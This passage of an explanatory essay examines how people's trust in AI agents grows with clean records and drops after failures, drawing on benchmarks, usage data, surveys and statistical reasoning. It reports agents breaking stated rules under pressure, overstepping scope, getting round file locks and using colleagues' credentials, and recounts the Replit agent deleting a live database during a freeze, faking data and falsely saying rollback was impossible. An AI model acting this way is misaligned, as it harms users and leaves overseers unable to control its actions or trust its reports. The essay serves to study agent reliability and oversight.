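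In another study, agents read the rule and broke it anyway. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, placed 12 openly available models in simulated workplaces with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could achieve the user's goal only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim that the company was holding for a fraud review. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared in an internal document and in 4.7% when the same rule appeared in the user's own instruction.

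The researchers then told the agents to finish the task and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. Violations rose to 43.6% for rules in documents and 8.5% for rules from the user. In 98.3% of the document cases, the text of the rule had appeared before the agent first used any workplace tool. The researchers had another model classify a sample of the violations, and the reason it found most often was the user's goal.

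The shop developer typed her instruction into the task itself, and this evidence suggests that it protects her far better there than it would on a page of the company's internal documentation. How much better depends heavily on the model. With the push to finish, violations of rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Few of the models were near the average, so a user can infer little about her own agent from the average alone.

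The user's behavior during the work also affects how often agents break rules. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested four models on three tasks that were impossible within the rules. Telling the agents to persist raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. In the three openly available models, violations occurred in 65.3% of runs when a simulated user told the persistent agent that she trusted it and asked it to carry on, and in 41.7% when the user kept asking for the basis of its last action. The simulated users followed scripts and there were only three tasks, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

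Some of these failures follow a pattern, so a user who knew the pattern could anticipate them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange medical care for simulated patients and need various people's consent along the way. Seven of the harder scenarios each contained one permission that almost every agent missed. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 52 runs of those scenarios, but broke at least one rule in every one of those runs. To anticipate such a failure, a user would already have to know which permission agents tend to miss in her kind of task, and then she could simply remind them.

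The timing of breaches does little to help users foresee them either. In *BABA-Bench* runs that achieved their outcomes, the first breach of a permission came at a median of 42% of the way through, and in 35% of those runs it came in the first third. Someone who watched only the opening minutes or checked only the final steps would miss many of them. In the 1,650 controlled sessions of *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), coding agents also tended to follow a simple instruction less often as they wrote more code. Making the instruction file longer or moving the instruction within it had no detectable effect. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that agents complied with the same policy at different rates when it was written in different styles. A developer can make compliance more likely by phrasing a rule well and repeating it, but she cannot tell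 how likely it is.

### Provoked rates and everyday rates

These percentages don't measure the chance that the developer's agent will connect to the database this afternoon. To study violations, researchers have to create situations where violations are likely, and a scenario with no permitted way to finish is much rarer in ordinary work than in *Unfinished-Bench*. Lim and Neo steered every session towards a temptation, but about seven in ten sessions still received the lowest possible score for overreach.

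*Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get a customer's explicit yes before changing anything. When simulated customers put pressure on them, agents running on Claude Haiku broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, and agents running on gpt-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. When the customers cooperated, the Haiku agent broke it in none of 50 tasks. In the first round with Haiku under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks because the records ended up in the expected state, so a user who judged the agent by its results would also have missed those violations.

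Tests with carefully worded requests may also understate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because users rarely spell out everything that is off limits. When Qu and colleagues wrote into the request exactly what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never overstepped on a set of paired scenarios. When they removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of them.

The closest thing to evidence from everyday use is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed logs of 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had violated a constraint the developer had stated in 38.33% of these episodes, and had acted beyond the scope of the request in 10.20%. Because these are shares of complaints, not of sessions, the first figure means roughly 6,200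 violated constraints, so at most about three sessions in ten contained one, and fewer if some sessions contained several. Many of the violations were minor, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to, and 90.5% of all episodes led to lost effort and trust, not irreversible damage. The overall rate of complaints fell over the period studied, but violated constraints made up a growing share of them.

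However, Tang and colleagues could count only the violations that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, presented 73 experienced users with scenarios in which an agent departed from what its user expected. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had never experienced a particular failure thought it harder to notice than people who had. If those impressions are right, a disproportionate number of the missed violations are serious.

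## How trust grows with use

Like most users, the shop developer will probably judge her agent by how it has behaved so far, not by a controlled test. Suppose she gives it ten jobs each workday for four weeks, and none of the 200 goes visibly wrong. She is now much more comfortable leaving it alone than she was on the first day, and the record partly justifies this.

### What a clean record proves

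Assume that the agent fails on a fixed share p of jobs, and that the outcome of one job doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n jobs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so the developer can work out which rate would make her record a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, or

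p ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a developer who sees 200 clean runs in a month, the bound is 1.5%. If the agent's true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of 200 clean runs would be less than 5%.

The bound is a worst case, and her best guess should be lower. If she started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her average estimate after 200 clean runs would be 1/202, or about 0.5%. But she still can't rule out a rate of 1.5%, and an agent with that rate has a 53% chance of failing at least once in the 50 jobs of her next working week.

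| Clean runs | Time at ten jobs a day | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 days | 14% |
| 50 | 1 week | 6% |
| 200 | 4 weeks | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 weeks | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 60 weeks | 0.1% |

A few weeks of trouble-free use is decent evidence that the agent doesn't often botch a help page. It is weak evidence about rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in a thousand jobs will probably not show up in 200. A team of 60 developers could collect 3,000 runs in a week, but only if they all used the same model on similar work and told each other about every failure. (One failure among the developer's 200 jobs would raise her bound to about 2.4%.)

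### Why an agent's record counts for less

The rule of three assumes that the agent stays the same, that future jobs resemble past ones, and that someone notices every failure, and none of these is safe to assume.

The maker can replace the model or change the program around it from one day to the next. If the shop developer's agent received a new model after job 150, only the last 50 jobs tested the agent she has now, and her bound goes back up to about 6%. Ignoring the earlier jobs is a little too strict, since they are still some guide and a new model usually does better on average. But a model that is better on average can still be worse in one respect. When Lim and Neo compared models, the one that most often got round a locked file was not the one that most often used a colleague's credentials.

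New jobs also differ from old ones. Most of the 200 may have been small repairs to reports and help pages, and success there is poor evidence about a change to how the shop calculates tax. The evidence is even weaker for her order about the live database. If only five of the 200 jobs gave the agent any reason to connect, she has five tests of that order, and the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate after five clean runs is 45%. (The shortcut 3/n is too crude for so few runs.) As people become more confident, they also hand over bigger and riskier jobs, so the new jobs differ even more from the ones their confidence is based on.

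Finally, a job counts as clean when nobody saw anything wrong with it, so a silent defect is recorded as a success. If the developer notices only a share d of the agent's failures, the rule of three limits only the rate of failures she notices, and the bound on the rate of all failures becomes 3/(n × d). After 200 clean jobs, that bound is 3% if she notices half of the failures and 7.5% if she notices one in five. She has no easy way to learn d, and the users Mittal and colleagues questioned thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice.

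An agent's clean record may mean only that nobody looked closely. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a company that sells communications software, found that 74% of the organisations had withdrawn or shut down an agent that dealt with customers. The share was 81% among those with the most mature rules for governing AI. These organisations may find faults that others miss, though they might also run more agents or riskier ones.

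### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

The most detailed figures on how users change come from Anthropic, which studied its own product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines usage data from Claude Code with a sample of 998,481 actions that other companies' agents took through Anthropic's public interface.

New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, switched on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had not simply stopped paying attention. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) The rise may be levelling off among the most experienced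 users, but there is too little data on them to be sure.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that changed little over the months Anthropic examined. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

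Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the finding that more experienced customers interrupt more often, because the staff figure counts interventions per session over time, while the customer figure counts interruptions per turn at different levels of experience.

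Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. The company sells the agent, so it benefits from this conclusion, and part of its evidence is weak. It compares the agent's longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is the length of task the model completes only half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

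### Better-aimed supervision or too much comfort

Anthropic infers that experienced users have stopped approving each action and instead let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting give this some support. The most common reason, in 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which people can only do if they are following the work.

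The rise from 5% to 9% could have happened without any increase in vigilance. A user who answers permission prompts can stop a bad action by refusing it, but once she switches on auto-approve, she can only stop it by interrupting. She may therefore interrupt in cases where she used to refuse. Anthropic's figures don't include refusals, so they don't show whether experienced users stop the agent more or less often overall. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

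The increases in auto-approval and in interruptions may come from different users. Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions ran without full auto-approve, and the extra interruptions could come mostly from those sessions. Some interruptions also had little to do with supervision. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. In another 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

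Some of the apparent growth in reliance may come from cautious users leaving rather than from anyone becoming more trusting. The curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad experience with it mostly never got that far.

By the rule of three, 50 clean sessions put the upper bound on the failure rate at 6%, and 750 put it at 0.4%. Use of auto-approve only doubled over that range, which looks modest beside a fifteenfold increase in evidence. But these users didn't have clean records, since they interrupted the agent in one turn out of eleven, and their sessions spanned several model releases. The longest turns kept lengthening smoothly through those releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that factors besides capability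 were involved, including heavy users' growing trust. The same pattern would also appear if users carried their confidence from each model to the next without restarting the count.

Early reliance is harder to justify from a user's own experience, because someone who turns on full auto-approve in her tenth session has almost no record to go by. She may have used similar agents before or be working in a disposable environment where mistakes do no harm, and Anthropic's figures don't separate these cases from carelessness.

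In data on other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that the rate drops because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users. Whatever the reason, it is worrying that people watched harder work less closely, although most of the actions were low-risk and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions and tended to find human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

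An agent's questions can also make it seem well supervised. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. A user could reasonably infer that the agent will speak up when it is unsure. But Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments, and the agents that got round file locks in Lim and Neo's sessions did not stop to ask.

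The study is good evidence that many experienced users still step in, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss. To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to plant errors in sessions and compare how many of them new and experienced users catch. Anthropic limits the optimistic reading to fields like software, where people can test, compare and review the output before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

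The February figures also predate a change in Claude Code's default settings. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so switching to auto-approve was some evidence of a user's trust. Since August, the default on several plans has been the automated reviewer, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. A user who now never sees a permission prompt may only have kept the default settings.

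### How small experiences add up

Usage data can't explain why people become more comfortable with agents. GitLab's *Building trust in agentic tools* (2026) examines this through a study of 13 people who use agents at companies of different sizes. GitLab sells agents to software teams, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. A study of 13 people can show how trust grows, but not how common any pattern is.

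GitLab's researchers found that people came to rely on an agent through many small experiences rather than at a single moment. They call these experiences "micro-inflection points" and sort them into four groups: the agent asks before a critical change and lets the user undo it, shows progress and explains errors, remembers preferences, and anticipates what the user will need next. Each good experience makes people slightly more willing to rely on the agent for the next task. GitLab describes this as compound growth, though one serious failure can erase weeks of accumulated trust.

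Each additional clean run adds less evidence than the one before. Going from 10 clean runs to 20 lowers the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 26% to 14%, while going from 200 to 210 lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each good experience adds as much confidence as the one before, or more, users will eventually trust the agent more than its record justifies, even when nothing has gone wrong.

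Many of these experiences are also evidence of something other than dependable work. An agent that remembers the shop developer's preferred coding style has shown that it can retain a preference. That saves her time and deserves some credit, but it is weak evidence of whether the sales report now counts refunded orders, or whether the agent would leave the database alone if its login failed. The experiences in the first group are more relevant because undoing a bad change, like using a sandbox, limits the harm from relying on the agent, though neither makes the agent more accurate.

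### What developers say they trust

Stated trust has to come from surveys, and most of the organisations that run them sell something connected to the answer.

The largest recent one is by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers that also licenses its content to AI companies as a way to make their models more trustworthy. It asked how far people trust what AI tools and agents produce for them at work. The 14,304 people who answered chose one of six replies:

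| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's figures don't show whether developers' trust in AI rose or fell in 2026. The company adds up the four replies that contain some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. But the 2025 survey asked a different question, about trust in the accuracy of AI output, and 33% of developers said they trusted it, down from 43% in 2024, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. The 31% in the announcement by Stack Overflow (2025) is the share who *distrusted* AI output in 2024, which rose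 to 46% in 2025. The new question also counts sceptics who would use AI only for trivial jobs as trusting it.

Libnanews' *Developers* reports that Stack Overflow recruited volunteers for the survey between 23 June and 5 August through its website, blog, mailing list and other channels. Our World in Data cautions that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. The replies are still useful for understanding how people think about trust. Most respondents chose a conditional answer, and the most popular condition was whether they could check the work. Relying on work they can check is close to calibrated reliance, provided they do check it.

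Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but developers seem fairly selective about what they use AI for. They mostly use it to write code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Daily users were more favourable to AI than respondents as a whole (71% against 62%). Use may build confidence, or people who already liked AI may use it more. Wider use may not automatically bring trust, since the favourable share in the earlier surveys fell from 77% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 while adoption grew.

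### Whether people check what they don't trust

The most quoted evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour is a January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese trade report on the results, says that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history).

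The gap between the 96% of developers who don't fully trust AI code and the 48% who always check it is smaller than it looks, because of how the questions were worded. The 96% includes everyone who trusts the code a great deal but not completely. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* reports that the 48% are those who "fully agree" that they always check, so someone who checks nearly every time may not be counted. Some developers who don't check code before committing it also review it before release, or a colleague does.

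Only 4% fully trusted the code, so even after these allowances, at least 48% of all respondents neither trusted it fully nor would say without reservation that they always check it. That can be sensible for a prototype that will be thrown away, but it is harder to defend for services a business can't do without. Respondents used AI for both, 88% for prototypes and 58% for critical services. The published results don't show whether people checked the critical code more often than the prototypes, so they aren't enough to call the behaviour overreliance.

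Other answers in the same survey suggest why developers don't always check AI code they distrust. Of the respondents, 61% said AI often produces code that looks right but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing code written by people. Checking can use up the time the agent was meant to save, so a developer in a hurry may accept a plausible result while still doubting it. Sonar benefits when developers worry about AI code, but their answers may still be accurate.

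A larger survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also found both heavy use and more reviewing. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 28,945 responses, more than half of working developers who use coding agents had completed over 60% of the past month's development tasks with an agent's help. But 58% of developers said they needed to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they needed to spend more time correcting or rewriting it.

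Programming experience seems to affect trust differently from experience with agents. Among developers with one or two years as professionals, 60% thought AI's solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. The more experienced developers were also more inclined to give agents project context, written specifications and ways to verify their work. So a beginner may trust an agent quickly because she compares its work with her own early efforts, and she is also less able to spot its mistakes.

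### What firms say they allow

Surveys of companies mostly measure policy, which is a less direct sign of trust than the headlines suggest. In July 2025, a research arm of Harvard Business Review surveyed 603 business and technology leaders. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey. According to Fortune (2025), 43% said they trusted agents with only limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes.

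A year later, a repeated survey by the technology news site VentureBeat appears to show trust falling. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a drop from 75% in July to 56% in August. These figures count firms that already let some changes go into live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review, or are building towards that within a year. In August, 32% of firms that deploy autonomous agents already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

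These are statements about rules and plans, and a manager can keep human approval because a regulator or customer expects it. The 56% also comes from a small sample of fewer than 120 people, because 16% of the 140 who answered in August worked at firms with no autonomous agents. August's respondents included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share fell in that group too, from 88% to 61%. The survey can't show that any firm changed its mind, because a separate group of volunteers answered each month, though Plumb treats the fall as a real shift within the surveyed organisations. July's share may also have been unusually high, since an earlier round of VentureBeat's survey had put it at two-thirds.

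According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of firms that fully trusted their automated tests of agents nearly tripled between June and July, from about one in twenty, while the share reporting that an agent had passed those tests and then failed a customer stayed at just under half. Most of the added trust came from firms that had not yet had such a failure. In August, 61% of the firms that test agents before release reported at least one such failure in the previous twelve months.

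## What a visible failure or a broken rule does to trust

A failure usually lowers people's trust in an agent more than a success raises it. Much of this difference makes sense when failures are rare, because one failure then raises the estimated failure rate more than one success lowers it, though the drop in trust can look unfair to an agent with a long clean record.

### How much one failure should count

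Suppose the shop developer again starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n jobs with k failures, her average estimate of the rate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 50 clean jobs, the estimated chance that the next job fails is 1/52, or 1.9%. If job 51 fails, the estimate rises to 2/53, or 3.8%, so the user is right to think the agent is about twice as likely to fail as she thought the day before.

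If job 51 had gone well, her estimate would have dropped only from 1.92% to 1.89%. One failure moves it 51 times as far as one more success, because she already expected a success and learns little from it. A failure is also a large setback for an agent with a longer record. After 200 clean jobs, one failure raises the estimate from 0.5% to 1.0%, and she would need another 201 clean jobs, about four weeks' work, to bring it back down. GitLab found that a serious failure can erase weeks of accumulated trust, and by this calculation that is roughly the right response.

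The size of the jump depends on what she believed beforehand. If she had thought it more likely that agents are either very reliable or very unreliable, one failure could raise her estimate from 1.0% to 2.9%. A failure can also teach her how long failures take to fix. Suppose she had assumed that a bad job takes half an hour to put right, and this one took eight hours. If she now treats eight hours as typical, the time she expects to lose per job goes from about 35 seconds to 18 minutes.

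But an estimated failure rate of 3.8% still means that about 96 jobs in 100 will succeed. A botched tax calculation is also better evidence about the agent's tax calculations than about its work on help pages. One failure doesn't justify giving up the agent altogether, unless the harm was severe enough to outweigh all the time the agent saves.

### What people do after a failure

Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) is a standard source for the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic asked students how much hypothetical news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and bad news had more effect than good news. This response could be rational, because people expect a plant to run safely and learn very little from a report that it did.

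In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed participants forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then had them choose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. People who had seen the algorithm perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

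By that standard, the developer should compare the agent with whoever would do the work instead. If she gets 5% of such jobs wrong herself, an agent that gets 3.8% wrong is still the better choice, and dropping it would be underreliance. However, the comparison is harder with agents than with forecasts, because a forecast is off by some amount, whereas an agent can fail in ways that a tired human colleague wouldn't, such as deleting a folder it was supposed to tidy.

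Experienced users of agents seem more forgiving than this research suggests. Mittal and colleagues collected 365 ratings of failure scenarios, 187 of them from people who had experienced that type of failure. These people rated the failure less serious than did people who found it plausible but had never experienced it, and their willingness to delegate again was nearly a point higher on a five-point scale. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the fix by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious and was still somewhat likely to delegate again.

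Mittal and colleagues relate this to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. Selection could also produce this result, because the study recruited people who use agents often and would have missed anyone who gave up on them after a disaster.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check an agent's work more carefully after it fails, which ratings of trust don't show. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it", and the researchers wanted to know how long such an effect lasts.

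Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills then completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect that passed the automated checks, and one with an obvious defect that failed them. A comment with the failed checks pointed to the problem. The order varied between participants but was the same in both rounds. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

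Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was around 4 whether or not they had found the defect, so it was almost useless as a warning of a missed one.

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but in only 35 did their tests produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those they misread it. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The shop developer's sales report could go wrong in much the same way. Rerunning the task's own example might not have shown the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would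 have, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. One correct task may therefore be enough to end the extra care that a failure prompts.

The samples are very small: the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. Even if every task were independent, the 95% ranges would overlap, at 29% to 71% and 0.2% to 41%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, and success on silent defects ranged from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest. The gap between the 24 tasks and the 11 remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants caught about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect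 suggestive, not conclusive.

If the effect is real, people relax much sooner than they should. By the formula above, someone whose first task with an agent fails should estimate a 2/3 chance that the second will fail. If the second appears to go well, the estimated chance that the third will fail is still 1/2.

Learning about a silent defect may have a longer effect than seeing an obvious one. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second. One participant, who had felt sure of all three programs, learned that one had failed, began to suspect traps and checked more thoroughly. In the second round, more of people's checks addressed the task's requirements, though they didn't check more often. Practice could also explain the improvement, and average confidence barely changed, from 4.17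 to 4.09.

Programmers with more Python skill also fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents often may not teach people to spot the agents' mistakes.

### Why a broken rule costs more than a mistake

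A botched report gives users reason to doubt an agent's ability, while connecting to the live database against the developer's instructions gives them reason to doubt its integrity, meaning whether it keeps to acceptable principles and limits. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* why people treat these two kinds of failure so differently.

People assume that a skilled person sometimes does poorly, for lack of effort or opportunity, while an unskilled person can't do very well. They therefore treat one excellent performance as strong evidence of skill, and one poor performance as only weak evidence against it. They judge integrity differently because they expect an honest person to be honest in every situation, and a dishonest person to be honest when it pays or when someone is watching. A single dishonest act therefore seems to be conclusive evidence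 of dishonesty, while a single honest act proves little.

This reasoning partly applies to software. Suppose that half of all agents never break an order like the developer's, and the other half break it in one out of ten jobs that give them a reason to. After 20 such jobs without a violation, the chance that she has a rule-breaking agent is about 11%, so the chance of a violation in the next job is about 1%. If the agent then breaks the order once, she knows it is the rule-breaking kind, and her estimate rises ninefold to 10%. By comparison, an ordinary mistake after 50 clean jobs only doubled her estimate.

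The jump is so large because the example assumes that some agents never break rules. Some evidence supports this. Voria and colleagues found that agents mostly followed a given instruction in every change or in none. After Lim and Neo added a written rule about locked files, two models never broke it, though a third sometimes did. If every agent broke rules occasionally and at random, a violation would count for no more than any other failure.

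People seem to react more strongly when a machine breaks a rule than when it performs badly. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites work by Clark on automation, which found that breaches of integrity reduce trust more than failures of competence. Among the 23 types of failure that Mittal and colleagues studied, users rated getting round a security control among the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5. It also strongly deterred them from delegating again, with average willingness at 2.14 out of 5. Only five of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it, so most were judging a scenario.

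### Apologies and denials

Kim and colleagues also tested what repairs trust after an accusation. In their first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter told the applicant that her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version, she was accused of doing this because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in the other, of doing it on purpose. She then either apologised, accepted responsibility and promised not to do it again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

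An apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. The difference appeared in how honest participants thought the job applicant was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. It did not appear in their ratings of her competence or in their general willingness to take a risk on her. Kim and colleagues argue that an apology admits guilt but also signals an intention to improve, and that people believe this signal more readily about skill than about honesty.

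A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The same pattern held on four of the five measures. Participants also trusted the applicant less when the ruling contradicted what she had said, so a guilty applicant generally did better if she had apologised. But when she was guilty of deliberate misconduct, participants rated her almost no worse on most measures for having lied about it. Neither an apology nor a denial appeared to restore trust to its level before the accusation. The participants were also judging a stranger from one video, whereas a developer may have worked with an agent for months and can look up what it did.

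Research on robots has produced mixed results on apologies, denials, explanations and promises, according to a review cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025). Some findings match those of Kim and colleagues. An apology can help when people attribute the robot's error to a lack of competence, and in a navigation task, the explanation that blamed a lack of integrity was the least effective. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that denial can be worse than no response, perhaps because people have often just watched the robot make the mistake.

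Apologies also become less effective with repeated violations. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four responses fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three violations. The violations may have come too close together for trust to recover. A robot that breaks a promise also loses more trust than a robot that offered a simpler repair.

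*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users broadly prefer chatbot apologies that explain the error, though they disagreed about what was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. The study measured which apologies people liked, not whether they were right to rely on the chatbot afterwards.

### What an agent's apology predicts

An agent's apology is evidence that it will behave better only if agents that will behave better are more likely to apologise than those that won't. If both are equally likely to apologise, the apology doesn't help the user predict how the agent will behave.

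Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, compared apologies with later behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The study covered four models and 8,640 games.

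How well an apology predicted cooperation depended on the model. After betraying a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then almost always cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of games when it apologised for its betrayal and in 41% when it didn't. Mistral Large 3 cooperated in only about 48% of games after such an apology. When both players had betrayed each other, it cooperated less often after apologising (49%) than when it hadn't apologised (94%).

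The models' stated reasons were no more reliable. Mistral Large 3 sometimes gave repairing trust as its reason for apologising after a betrayal, but about half of those games ended in mutual betrayal. A game between two copies of a model is very different from a developer's everyday work, and Ufeoshi and colleagues looked only at the next move. Even so, a user has little reason to be reassured by her agent's apology if she doesn't know how its apologies relate to its later conduct.

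### The Replit database

The best-known case of an apologetic agent is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds applications from written requests. On 17 July he called it the most addictive app he had ever used, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which reproduces a news report by The Register. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up faults with fake data and reports.

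Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data.

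When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, ignored his instructions and panicked when its queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that he couldn't recover the data because the database couldn't be rolled back to an earlier version, but the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback as reversing database changes.

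Lemkin could not have told from how contrite or confident the agent sounded that its confession was accurate but its claim about recovery was false. If he had believed that claim, he would have given up data that he could restore. He later told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the claim and found out that it was wrong.

The agent's explanation that it panicked is weak evidence too. The log of its actions could show that a query returned nothing shortly before the deletion. But the agent wrote its account afterwards, in answer to an angry user, so the account may not describe what caused the command even if it fits the log. Tom's Hardware adds that Lemkin had asked the agent to write an apology email about earlier problems before the deletion, and that he said the email contained lies or half-truths.

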